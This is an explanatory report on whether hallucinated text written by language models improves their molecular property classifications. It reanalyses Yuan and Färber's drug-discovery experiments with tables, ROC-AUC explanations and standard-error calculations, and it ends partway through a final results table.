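# Can hallucinated text improve a language model's classifications?

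## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean for one to help?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Its output is nearly always fluent but not always true. Researchers call a fluent passage a hallucination when it is false, or when the source the model was working from does not support it. Most research on hallucination aims to detect it or make it rarer, since an invented side effect or court ruling can do damage. A few studies, though, report that models sometimes classify things more accurately when researchers add hallucinated text to the prompt (the input a model reads before answering). *Hallucinations Can Improve Large Language Models in Drug Discovery* (Yuan and Färber, 2025) reports this for molecules, and *HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it mainly for images. It is harder to establish whether the false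 parts of the text cause the improvement, partly because of the word "hallucination" itself.

### Factuality and faithfulness

*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines them as output that "appears credible but is factually incorrect or not faithful to the provided context". This covers factuality errors, which are false statements about the world, and faithfulness errors, which are statements that the given input does not support, whether or not they are true. Many mistakes are both. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine contradicts the article and is also false.

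However, a detail can be one kind of hallucination without being the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article described how Zac Goldsmith became a candidate for mayor of London, and a model's summary added the year of the election, 2016. The year was correct, and the journalist's own summary included it, but nothing in the article supported it. Maynez and colleagues call such a detail a "factual hallucination". The same summary also got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin". But when trained annotators checked the summaries of 500 articles, they found that over 90% of the details with no basis in the article were wrong.

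A factual hallucination can help by adding a true fact that the model happened to know, so its benefit doesn't depend on falsehood being useful. Maynez and colleagues accepted hallucinations that improve a summary, as long as the summary agrees with the document and with background knowledge. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, likewise thought that factual hallucinations could lead to better summaries.

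Usage of "hallucination" is not settled. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts a correct statement as a factual hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it, and reserves "faithfulness" for whether the model follows the user's instructions. Some writers prefer "confabulation", psychologists' term for a false memory reported without intent to deceive, but "hallucination" remains the usual term. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) mentions confabulation only as an analogy.

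A formula specifies a molecule's structure, so a statement about structure that contradicts it is both unfaithful to the formula and false. But a statement about what the molecule does in the body may well be true even though the formula does not state it.

### Generator and predictor

The experiments share a two-step design. First, a model called the generator receives an input, such as a molecule, and writes a description of it. Then the researchers paste the description into a new prompt, along with the original input and a yes/no question, and a model called the predictor answers the question. The generator and the predictor may be the same model.

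Yuan and Färber's first prompt casts the model as an expert in drug discovery, presents a molecule, and asks for a description in natural language. Their second prompt repeats the molecule, adds the description, and asks a question such as "Does the molecule have the ability to inhibit HIV replication?", with an instruction to answer only yes or no. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its answer is whichever of the two permitted words has the higher probability:

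answer = the y in {Yes, No} with the largest P(y | molecule, description, question)

The second prompt contains no warning that the description may be wrong and no information about who wrote it. To see what the description contributes, Yuan and Färber compare the result with two baselines. One omits the description, and the other replaces it with a reference description from MolT5, a smaller model trained to translate molecules into English.

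One study gives some reason to expect that a few sentences of English could substantially affect a predictor's accuracy. In *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested models that they had trained to answer questions about molecules. Hiding the molecule's structure lowered accuracy by about 5%. Replacing the drug's name in the question with "this molecule", or adding a distracting second name, lowered it by about 21%. The models had learned to associate properties with names and made little use of the structure.

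### Scoring the predictor: ROC-AUC

Accuracy, the share of answers a yes/no classifier gets right, is misleading when one answer is rare. In Yuan and Färber's HIV test set, only 175 of 4,113 molecules inhibit the virus, so a predictor that always answered "no" would be right 96% of the time without using any information about the molecules.

ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It needs a score for each case, for instance the probability that the predictor gives to "Yes". It is then the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, one whose true answer is yes, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Counting pairs gives the same number:

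ROC-AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (all positive–negative pairs)

Suppose a test has two positive cases, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative cases, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Matching each positive with each negative makes four pairs. The positive case scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is three out of four, or 75%. A perfect ranking would get 100%. A predictor that gave every case the same score would tie every pair and get 50%, as random guessing does on average.

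On a large test, a ROC-AUC far below 50% means that the predictor's scores track the property in the wrong direction. On a small test, it may be due to chance. If the positives in the example had scored 0.6 and 0.2 and the negatives 0.8 and 0.4, only one pair in four would be in order, for a ROC-AUC of 25%, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 75%. Several of Yuan and Färber's baseline averages are below 50%. A rise from such a baseline to 50% improves the score, but the predictor has only gone from ranking backwards to ranking at random, which hardly makes it a useful classifier.

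### Reading a SMILES string

The molecules in these prompts are written in SMILES, a notation David Weininger introduced in 1988 that represents a structure as one line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, such as C for carbon, N for nitrogen, O for oxygen and Br for bromine. Atoms next to each other in the line share a bond. An equals sign marks a double bond and a hash sign a triple bond. Round brackets enclose a side branch. Two matching digits close a ring by joining atoms that are apart in the line, and lower-case letters mark the atoms of an aromatic ring such as benzene. Square brackets hold an atom that needs extra information, such as an electric charge.

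SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms. The reader adds as many as each atom needs to reach its usual number of bonds, which is four for carbon, three for nitrogen and two for oxygen. Ethanol (CH3CH2OH), for example, is written `CCO`.

### One description, claim by claim

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Yuan and Färber examine a description that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote of a molecule whose SMILES string begins

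`CC1(Br)C(=O)NC(=O)N(C2CC(O)C(CO)O2)`

and runs on, without a gap, to end in

`C1N=[N+]=[N-]`

The two 1s close a six-membered ring. It carries a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens), a bromine atom and two carbonyl groups, which are carbons with a double bond to oxygen. The two 2s close a five-membered sugar ring. At the end of the line comes an azide group, three nitrogens in a row, with a positive charge on the middle one and a negative charge on the last. A chemist would recognise a modified form of thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA. GPT-3.5's description is much vaguer than that:

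| What the description asserts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule consists of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and bromine | True | These are exactly its five elements |
| It has a central ring with functional groups, including carbonyl | Roughly true | It has two rings, and the carbonyl carbons belong to one of them |
| It contains a positively charged atom and a negatively charged one | True | Both are in the azide group |
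| The charges give it "an overall charge" | False | One positive and one negative charge cancel |
| It has a "complex structure" and "unique properties" | Empty | The same words would fit almost any drug |
| It has "potential applications in drug discovery" | Empty | No test could refute this |

So the description makes one plainly false claim, about the charge. It correctly says that the molecule contains hydrogen, but Yuan and Färber treat this as a clear hallucination, calling it "obviously incorrect" on the ground that no hydrogen is present. The string has no H only because SMILES leaves hydrogens out. Filling them in gives five on the six-membered ring and its attachments and nine on the sugar, fourteen in all, and the full formula is C10H14BrN5O5. They also list the remark about potential applications as a hallucination because it is "unrelated" information, although it is not false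 either. The August 2025 revision (Yuan and Färber) no longer includes the case study.

Yuan and Färber labelled the other descriptions using an automatic factual-consistency score, which estimates how far each description agrees with the one MolT5 wrote for the same molecule. A low score is therefore evidence of falsehood only where MolT5 is right. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, found MolT5 describing acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, as a ketone and a methyl ester, neither of which it is. Yuan and Färber's own appendix contains a similar error. For `N#Cc1ccccc1O`, a benzene ring with a nitrile group and a hydroxyl group, the MolT5 reference derives the molecule from pyridine, whose ring contains a nitrogen atom, but this molecule has no nitrogen in its ring. The supposedly hallucinated description, by the model Llama-3.1-8B, is more accurate than the reference, since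 it correctly reports a benzene ring with a nitrile group and an oxygen attached, and goes wrong mainly in naming the oxygen's group.

There are better checks for claims about a molecule's structure. Cook and Masala extract each structural claim from a description, compute the molecule's actual features from its SMILES string with the chemistry program RDKit, and mark the claim as verified or hallucinated. This method could have checked the claim about the charge, but it cannot check claims about "potential applications". Image captions have no formula to check against, and He and colleagues have several automatic detectors vote on whether a caption is hallucinated. Their detector was right 81.76% of the time on TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions that invite false answers, and they note that even human annotators may disagree.

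### Three claims that sound alike

"Hallucinations improve the predictor" can mean that added text helps, that text containing errors helps, or that the errors themselves help. Evidence for one of these claims is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Running the same predictor on the same cases with and without the description is enough to show whether the added text helps. But a gain would not show that the description's content mattered, since a longer prompt might change the answers regardless of its content. Giving the predictor a description of a different molecule, of about the same length, would help settle that.

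The claim that text containing errors helps needs the same comparison, plus a check that the descriptions do contain errors. For the reasons above, that check has to compare the descriptions with the molecule itself, not with another model's account of it. Even then, the errors may not be what helped. GPT-3.5's description gets the elements right and the charge wrong. If it improved a predictor's answer, the correct list of elements might be the cause, and the error might have had no effect or slightly reduced the improvement.

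Falsehood itself is useful only if the errors in a description improve the classifications, and comparing results with and without a description cannot test that. The test requires a matched control, a second text of the same length, style and source that differs only in being true. One could take GPT-3.5's description, change "an overall charge" to "no overall charge", and leave every other word alone. If predictors did reliably better with the false version over many molecules and many such edits, the errors themselves would be helping. A reference text from a different model is a poor substitute because it also differs in length, vocabulary and detail, and may itself be false.

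He and colleagues come closer to the right design. They run the predictor with no caption, with a faithful caption and with a hallucinated one. The same model writes both captions from the same prompt, with the same settings and length limit. The quantity of interest is the accuracy with the hallucinated caption minus the accuracy with the faithful one. The model still writes the two captions separately, so the hallucinated one may be more detailed as well as less true.

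Even with a good control, a condition with no description is still necessary. A false description could produce better predictions than its corrected version while both produced worse predictions than the input alone. The errors would then help in the narrow sense, but it would still be better to leave the description out.

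## What did the molecule experiments find?

The first version of Yuan and Färber's study, from January 2025, reports that hallucinated descriptions improved six of the seven models they tested. They revised it in August 2025 with two more authors, Qu and Kangen. The revision keeps the original scores but claims only that hallucinations help some models. It also adds a stronger baseline, accurate facts from a chemical database. Six of the seven models scored higher with those facts than with any hallucinated text.

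### Why ask a language model about a molecule?

Developing a drug takes 10 to 16 years and costs more than $2.8 billion, according to figures that Cook and Masala cite. In the early stages, chemists have far more candidate molecules than they can test. If a program could determine from a molecule's structure that it is toxic or cannot reach the brain, chemists could drop it before spending money to make it.

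Developers usually train such a program on molecules whose properties a laboratory has already measured. *MoleculeNet* (2017), which introduced the datasets used in this study, describes these measurements as expensive to gather, so molecular datasets are usually much smaller than those in other areas of machine learning. A language model can answer without this training, using what it learned from general text. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested nine model variants this way and found that, without any worked examples, they could predict properties in a dataset published after their training data ended. However, *MolRGen* (2026) found that specialised programs outperformed every language model it evaluated, particularly when the property was a number.

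Yuan and Färber expected hallucinated text to help because drug discovery needs creativity, and they think hallucination closely resembles the way creative work recombines and extends existing knowledge. They give Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin as an example of a valuable unintended outcome. More practically, they thought a hallucinated description might still mention what kind of compound the molecule is or what it could be used for, which could help a model tell molecules apart. By contrast, Li and colleagues, who also study text about molecules, count any "non-existent or counterfactual scientific entities" in it as a fault and try to reduce them.

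The argument from creativity applies better to designing new molecules than to this experiment, where the model only answers yes-or-no questions about existing ones.

### The five tasks

Yuan and Färber used five datasets from MoleculeNet, a public collection of data on more than 700,000 compounds. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing.

| Dataset | What the prompt asks about the molecule | Test molecules | True answer "yes" |
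|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Can it inhibit HIV replication? | 4,113 | 175 |
| BBBP | Can it penetrate the blood–brain barrier? | 205 | 172 |
| ClinTox | Did it fail clinical trials because of toxicity? | 148 | 11 |
| SIDER | Does it cause side effects on the reproductive system or breast? | 143 | 74 |
| Tox21 | Could it disturb the mitochondrial membrane potential? | 783 | 108 |

SIDER and Tox21 each contain several questions. SIDER sorts the side effects of marketed drugs into 27 groups by organ system, and Tox21 measures toxicity on 12 biological targets. Yuan and Färber picked the question in each dataset with the most even balance of positive and negative cases. For Tox21 this was SR-MMP, a test concerning the voltage across the membrane of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In the first version of the paper, they mistook the abbreviation for matrix metalloproteinases,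 a family of enzymes, but the prompt uses the right meaning.

Yuan and Färber used a scaffold split for the HIV and BBBP datasets. This groups molecules by their core framework of rings and puts each whole group in either the training data or the test data, which stops a trained model from succeeding by recognising near-copies of molecules it has seen. Yuan and Färber did not train their models, so the split only determined which molecules they tested.

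The experiments report ROC-AUC for each of the five tasks and their unweighted average. A SIDER molecule therefore affects the average far more than an HIV molecule does, and a fifth of the average depends on how a model ranks ClinTox's 11 positive cases.

### From description to answer

All seven models served as both generators and predictors. Four are general models whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral's Ministral-8B, and Falcon3-Mamba-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. ChemLLM-7B had extra training in chemistry, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind current ones.

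Yuan and Färber asked only for a description in natural language. They capped each description at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some stop mid-sentence. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0.6.

Every predictor read every generator's text, including its own, before answering yes or no. This gave 49 generator-predictor pairs, each scored on all five tasks.

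Yuan and Färber used a model called HHEM-2.1-Open to score the factual consistency of each language model's descriptions with MolT5's descriptions of the same molecules. Average scores ranged from 7.42% for Llama-3-8B to 20.89% for ChemLLM. Yuan and Färber read these scores as evidence of extensive hallucination, although MolT5's own errors also lower them.

### The baselines

The simplest baseline is the SMILES string alone, with nothing in the place of the description.

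The second baseline puts MolT5's text in the same place. MolT5 typically names a molecule's chemical class, the compound it derives from and sometimes a biological role. It often leaves out properties that matter for these tasks, such as LogP, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in fat than in water and affects whether it can enter the brain. Cook and Masala tried a range of prompts, some of which asked for LogP, and MolT5 gave a value in 0.1% of its descriptions, compared with 57.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's values were off by 2.7 on average, which is an error of about 500-fold because the scale is logarithmic. A general model's description can thus contain more task-relevant material than MolT5's, even when much of that material is wrong.

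The August 2025 revision added a third baseline, descriptions assembled by fixed rules from PubChem, the US National Institutes of Health's public database of chemicals. The revision treats these descriptions as accurate, so they are a better test than MolT5's text of whether a predictor would do just as well with true descriptions. However, PubChem does not cover every molecule.

### The main results

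The table gives each predictor's average ROC-AUC, in percent, with each baseline and with whichever generator's text helped it most.

| Predictor | SMILES alone | MolT5 text | PubChem facts | Best hallucinated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.21 | 54.68 | 60.65 | 58.61 (from Ministral) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.71 | 46.28 | 64.08 | 60.07 (from GPT-3.5) |
| Ministral-8B | 56.62 | 53.09 | 62.25 | 59.39 (from GPT-4o) |
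| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.13 | 43.93 | 45.47 | 53.69 (from GPT-4o) |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.34 | 48.27 | 54.69 | 51.28 (from GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.97 | 56.53 | 64.98 | 54.57 (from GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.91 | 47.80 | 56.08 | 55.26 (from GPT-4o) |

The first version's headline result is an "18.35% gain" for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score rose from 41.71 to 60.07 when given GPT-3.5's descriptions. The gain is in percentage points and equals 44% of the starting score. It varied widely across tasks. ClinTox rose from 35.30 to 73.19 and accounts for about two fifths of the total gain, while SIDER rose by less than three points.

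Llama-3-8B, the slightly older model from the same company, scored 61.21 with the formula alone and lost between 2.60 and 12.26 points when it was also given a generator's text. No model given hallucinated descriptions matched 61.21, so the best way to use these seven models without PubChem was to give Llama-3-8B only the formula. Even that score is modest, since conventional programs trained on MoleculeNet's HIV data score between about 69 and 79 on that task, where Llama-3-8B scored 67.78.

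Yuan and Färber concluded that hallucinations can improve language models because every predictor except Llama-3-8B scored higher with at least one generator's text than with the SMILES string alone. But hallucinated text improved the score in only 23 of the 49 pairings of predictor and generator. Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-Mamba improved with all seven generators, which accounts for 14 of the 23. Both had scored below 50 with the SMILES string alone, meaning they ranked molecules slightly worse than chance. The other five predictors improved in 9 of their 35 pairings.

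The comparison with PubChem is stronger evidence against the idea that false text has a special value. Hallucinated text beat PubChem's facts in 6 of the 49 pairings, all with Falcon3-Mamba as the predictor. Falcon3-Mamba scored 53.69 with GPT-4o's descriptions and 45.47 with the facts. The revision presents this 8.22-point advantage as its most notable result, but Falcon3-Mamba stayed close to chance whatever text it was given. Averaged over the seven predictors, PubChem's facts added 7.8 points to the SMILES baseline, nearly twice as much as the best generator's text.

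### Whose descriptions helped?

| Generator | Agreement with MolT5 (%) | Average change from SMILES alone (points) | Predictors improved, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.88 | +4.07 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | +1.60 | 3 |
| ChemLLM | 20.89 | +1.40 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.42 | +0.82 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 13.58 | +0.56 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.97 | −0.31 | 3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 9.42 | −1.65 | 2 |

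GPT-4o's descriptions were the most useful by a wide margin, and they helped every predictor except Llama-3-8B. Compared with MolT5's text, they added 4.54 points on average.

The agreement scores show no tendency for more hallucinated text to help more. One would expect that tendency if hallucination itself were the source of the benefit. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same score (7.88% and 7.97%), but GPT-4o's text raised the average by four points, while Llama's slightly lowered it. GPT-4o was probably the most capable of the seven models, and its text may have helped because it contained more correct chemistry. The agreement score can't show whether this is so, because it doesn't compare a description with the molecule.

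The effect also depended heavily on which model read the descriptions. GPT-3.5's descriptions produced the largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B, but they lowered Ministral's score by 6.93 points and GPT-3.5's own score by 2.87.

### What kinds of error did the helpful descriptions contain?

The revision sorts hallucinations about molecules into four types. A structural misdescription is a false but chemically plausible statement about a molecule's structure, such as that it has a ring it actually lacks. A functional hallucination is speculation about what the molecule does in the body. Analogical hallucinations liken the molecule to other compounds, and generic ones are too vague to be about any particular molecule.

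DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, labelled the descriptions. It received the SMILES string and the description, with instructions to list the types that applied, most important first, and explain its choice. It could also answer "No hallucination". A check of its labels gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, which is usually considered moderate. Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

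For this analysis, the revised study looked only at Falcon3-Mamba, the predictor that had gained most consistently. It counted a hallucination as beneficial if the predictor answered correctly and with more confidence than it had with any of the baselines. Of the 18,872 cases that qualified, about 85% were structural misdescriptions, 12% were functional hallucinations, and the rest were of two other types. The revision concludes that false statements about structure are the most useful kind. That conclusion also depends on how common they are among the descriptions that did not help, since a model asked to describe a structure will mostly make mistakes about structure.

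The count of 18,872 beneficial descriptions is hard to reconcile with the percentages published beside it. Seven generators each described 5,392 test molecules, which makes 37,744 descriptions, and 18,872 is exactly half of them. But the revision's percentages of beneficial descriptions for each dataset and generator imply a count of about 28,000. The percentages might leave out the molecules that PubChem does not cover, which could explain the gap.

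A description can count as beneficial without improving the ranking that ROC-AUC measures. On the HIV task, 92.2% of GPT-3.5's descriptions counted as beneficial, yet Falcon3-Mamba's ROC-AUC with them was 51.63, barely above chance. Nearly all the molecules in that test are negative, so text that always raised the predictor's probability of "No" would almost always count as beneficial, even if it didn't help the predictor find the few positive ones.

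### Does a bigger model gain more?

Yuan and Färber tested the effect of model size by having four Llama models read the same seven sets of descriptions. The last column averages each model's scores over the seven generators.

| Predictor | SMILES alone | MolT5 text | Hallucinated text, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.71 | 54.49 | 52.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.77 | 47.44 | 47.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.71 | 46.28 | 54.09 |
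| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.89 | 49.99 | 52.30 |

The researchers concluded that larger models benefit more from hallucinated text, with the effect levelling off at around 8 billion parameters. This holds only in comparison with MolT5's text, where the difference was −2.2 points for the smallest model, +7.8 for the 8B model and +2.3 for the largest. Compared with the SMILES string alone, the smallest model gained 11.6 points and the largest 5.4. With hallucinated text, these two models scored practically the same, although one is 70 times the size of the other.

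### Temperature

A higher temperature makes a model's text more varied and usually less accurate. If hallucination helps, raising the temperature might improve the predictions. Yuan and Färber had Llama-3.1-8B write descriptions at five temperatures, then gave them back to the model as input. Agreement with MolT5 stayed near 8% at the four lower temperatures and fell to 6.82% at the highest.

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
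|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ROC-AUC | 57.10 | 54.73 | 57.02 | 56.05 | 54.20 |

The most hallucinated descriptions gave the lowest score and the most conservative ones gave the highest, but the five scores span less than three points. Yuan and Färber emphasise that all five beat this model's SMILES baseline (41.71) and MolT5 baseline (46.28).

In the main experiment, where the temperature was 0.6, the same model scored only 46.57 when reading its own descriptions. In the temperature experiment, two settings on either side of 0.6 gave 57.02 and 56.05. So two runs of nearly the same experiment differed by about ten points, far more than the score changed with temperature.

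### Six languages

The first version also tested whether the language of the description matters. Llama-3.1-8B described each molecule in English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, then answered the questions with those descriptions in the prompt. Chinese had the highest average score (57.81), although Meta does not list Chinese or Japanese among the model's supported languages. French was next (56.21), followed by English (55.88), Spanish (54.21), German (53.82) and Japanese (51.59). Chinese was not the best language on any single task. English scored highest on HIV and BBBP, French on ClinTox, German on SIDER and Spanish on Tox21.

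Yuan and Färber found that much of the "Chinese" text was in Pinyin, which writes Chinese in Roman letters, with long explanations in English. In their example, the descriptions only loosely matched the molecule, `N#Cc1ccccc1O`, a benzene ring with a nitrile and a hydroxyl group. The English text was nearly right. The Chinese text, mostly in English, explained the string symbol by symbol and then named benzotriazole, a different compound with three nitrogens. The German text named a hydrazide, the French an isocyanide, the Japanese a ketone called 3-quinuclidinone, and the Spanish an aniline with a hydroxyl group.

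These are different molecules with different properties, so a predictor that relied on the chemistry in the text should have done worse when the language changed, but the averages changed by at most six points. One example can't establish how accurate the descriptions in each language were overall, but the result would make sense if the predictor responded partly to the presence of a description, not only to its chemistry.

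### The two versions and what followed

The revision omits the language test and a case study of which words in a description Llama-3.1-8B attended to most. It adds the PubChem baseline, the four types and the count of beneficial cases. Its main text features three generators (Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and ChemLLM), so the largest gain shown there for Llama-3.1-8B is 15.80 points, with Llama-3-8B's text. The 18.35-point gain is still in the full table of results. In the first version, Yuan and Färber guessed that remarks about a molecule's potential uses make the predictor more confident. The explanation proposed in the revision is that false structural statements work as "implicit counterfactuals", imagined alternatives that improve the model's understanding of the real molecule.

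Yuan and Färber's paper appears to still be a preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as one, though that record predates the revision. Yuan's home page does not list it among accepted papers either, but the latest news there is from April 2025.

No exact replication of Yuan and Färber's work seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a study by He and colleagues, which does not cite that work but includes the BBBP task with almost the same prompts. On that task, three of the seven models tested were more accurate with hallucinated descriptions than with faithful ones, and four were less accurate.

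## Are the gains on molecules real?

Some of the gains are real. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose by 18 points to 60.07 when it was given GPT-3.5's descriptions, which is very unlikely to be luck alone. Most of the other gains are small enough to be luck, and the experiments don't link any of the gains to errors in the text. The August 2025 revision of the study, *Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), lists all its scores in an appendix but gives no margins of error. The averages, error margins and counts below are new calculations from those scores unless a source is cited.

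### The scores moved towards 50%

The table lists the predictors by their score with the SMILES string alone, lowest first.

| Predictor | SMILES alone | Average over the seven generators' text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.71 | 54.09 | +12.38 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.13 | 49.60 | +5.47 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.34 | 47.43 | +1.09 |
| GPT-4o | 49.91 | 51.43 | +1.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.97 | 50.26 | −3.71 |
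| Ministral-8B | 56.62 | 53.11 | −3.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.21 | 54.46 | −6.75 |

Only the two models with the lowest starting scores improved with every generator, and the model with the highest starting score got worse with every generator. The seven scores span 19.5 points with the formula alone, but only 8 to 14 with any single generator's text. In 34 of the 49 pairings, the score was closer to 50 with the text than without it. Generated text raised the overall average from 50.6 to 51.5.

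One would expect this if the text merely diluted the formula's influence. Suppose a predictor is more likely to answer "Yes" when the SMILES string is long, but long strings happen to belong mostly to molecules whose correct answer is "No". Adding a paragraph that varies haphazardly from molecule to molecule, even a useless one, makes the ranking more random, so a score of 42 rises and a score of 61 falls. With PubChem's facts, by contrast, the scores still span 19.5 points, but their average is 58.3.

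Dilution cannot carry a score past 50, however, and Llama-3.1-8B went well past it.

A ranking that is reliably wrong also contains information, because it can be reversed. Reversing Llama-3.1-8B's formula-only ranking would give 100 − 41.71 = 58.29, which is more than it scored with six of the seven generators' text. Falcon3-Mamba's reversed ranking would score 55.87, more than it scored with any generator's text. The strongest hint comes from the HIV task, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.10 with the formula alone, or 61.90 when reversed. In the temperature experiment, where the model read its own descriptions, its five HIV scores were between 60.03 and 62.85. The descriptions may have done little more than reverse a ranking the model already had.

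Reversal is useful as a diagnostic but not for screening molecules, because one needs the true answers to know that a ranking is backwards. The right direction also differs between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's SIDER ranking was slightly better than chance (52.70), so reversing it would make it worse. A chemist with enough labelled molecules to choose the direction for each task could use them to train a classifier instead. Adding descriptions, by contrast, improved Llama-3.1-8B's ranking without any labels, which counts partly in the researchers' favour.

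### How large a gain could luck produce?

If a predictor's scores had nothing to do with the property, its ROC-AUC would still rarely be exactly 50, because some positive molecules would land high or low in the ranking by accident. The standard error measures the typical size of these accidents. For m positives and n negatives, it is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

ClinTox has 11 positives and 137 negatives, so its standard error is √(149 / 18,084) = 0.091, or 9.1 points. About 95% of random rankings fall within two standard errors of 50, or between 32 and 68 for ClinTox. The table applies the formula to the study's best-known result, Llama-3.1-8B given GPT-3.5's text.

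| Task | Positives | Negatives | Standard error (points) | Score | Distance from 50, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 175 | 3,938 | 2.2 | 64.66 | +6.6 |
| BBBP | 172 | 33 | 5.5 | 47.20 | −0.5 |
| ClinTox | 11 | 137 | 9.1 | 73.19 | +2.6 |
| SIDER | 74 | 69 | 4.8 | 55.57 | +1.1 |
| Tox21 | 108 | 675 | 3.0 | 59.70 | +3.2 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | 60.07 | +4.1 |

The standard error of the average comes from squaring the five standard errors, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by five. ClinTox accounts for more than half of the sum of squares. Moving one toxic molecule from the bottom of the ClinTox ranking to the top adds 9.1 points to the ClinTox score and 1.8 to the five-task average.

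The score of 60.07 is four standard errors above chance, so the signal is real. The strongest evidence for it comes from HIV and Tox21, because the ClinTox score, though higher, is much less precise. Of the 49 pairings, 9 score above 54.9, which is two standard errors above chance. The predictor is Llama-3-8B in three of these, but that model did better without any text. The predictor is Llama-3.1-8B in another four, and Ministral and GPT-4o in one each, both reading GPT-4o's descriptions.

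A gain is the difference between two scores, so it is less certain than either of them. If the two scores varied independently, the standard error of the gain would be about 3.5 points. They come from the same molecules, so the true figure could be somewhat smaller or larger. Of the 49 changes, eight are gains of more than 7 points, six by Llama-3.1-8B and two by Falcon3-Mamba, and five are losses of more than 7 points. With 49 comparisons, chance alone would produce two or three changes that large. A stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons is about 11 points. Four gains exceed it, all by Llama-3.1-8B, and so does one loss, the 12.26 points that Llama-3-8B lost when it was given Falcon3-Mamba's text.

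Llama-3.1-8B's largest gain also survives without ClinTox. Over the other four tasks, its average rose from 43.31 to 56.78, a gain of 13.5 points.

Falcon3-Mamba scored 8.22 points higher on average with GPT-4o's text than with PubChem's facts, but this gain is more fragile because 71% of it comes from one task, ClinTox. With PubChem's facts, Falcon3-Mamba ranked most of ClinTox's 11 toxic molecules low and scored 24.55. With GPT-4o's text, it ranked them about as well as chance and scored 53.55. On the other four tasks, the average gain is 3.0 points.

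These margins are probably too narrow. The formula treats every molecule as independent, but the HIV and BBBP test sets contain groups of related molecules, which a predictor may get right or wrong together. The appendix's table on model size also lists agreement scores for Llama-3.1-8B that are identical to those another table gives for Llama-3-8B, which may be a clerical error. If the two models' files were mixed up, that might help explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored about ten points lower with its own descriptions in the main experiment than in the temperature experiment.

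### Picking the best of seven

Six of the seven predictors scored higher with at least one generator's text than with the formula alone, which is about what chance would produce. Each predictor's formula-only score was compared with seven other scores. If the text made no difference, all orderings of the eight scores would be equally likely, and the formula-only score would be the highest only one time in eight. About six of the seven predictors (7 × 7/8) would therefore be expected to improve with at least one generator.

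The revision's main table adds to the problem by showing only three of the seven generators: ChemLLM, plus the open-source model and the OpenAI model whose text had produced the largest average gains. The score rose above the SMILES baseline in 12 of the 21 pairings in that table, but in only 11 of the 28 left to the appendix. Another table in the appendix combines GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o into a "GPT Family" and takes the better of the two for each dataset. This gives Llama-3.1-8B a gain of 19.98 points, which no single generator's descriptions achieved.

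A fairer test would choose the generator for each predictor by how much its text helped the other six. That rule selects GPT-4o every time. GPT-4o's descriptions improved six of the seven predictors, and the average gain across all seven was 4.1 points. This is better evidence for the researchers' claim than any best-of-seven figure. But Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-Mamba account for much of that average, and the other five predictors gained only 0.9 points on average. All seven also ranked the same molecules, so descriptions that happened to suit this test set could have helped several predictors at once.

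### Where accurate facts helped

PubChem's facts gave higher averages than any generator's text for six of the seven predictors. Each task's average across the predictors shows where that advantage came from.

| Task | SMILES alone | Hallucinated text, all 49 pairings | MolT5 text | PubChem facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 52.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| BBBP | 43.2 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 62.7 |
| ClinTox | 45.5 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 55.8 |
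| SIDER | 54.0 | 51.1 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Tox21 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 56.6 | 63.2 |

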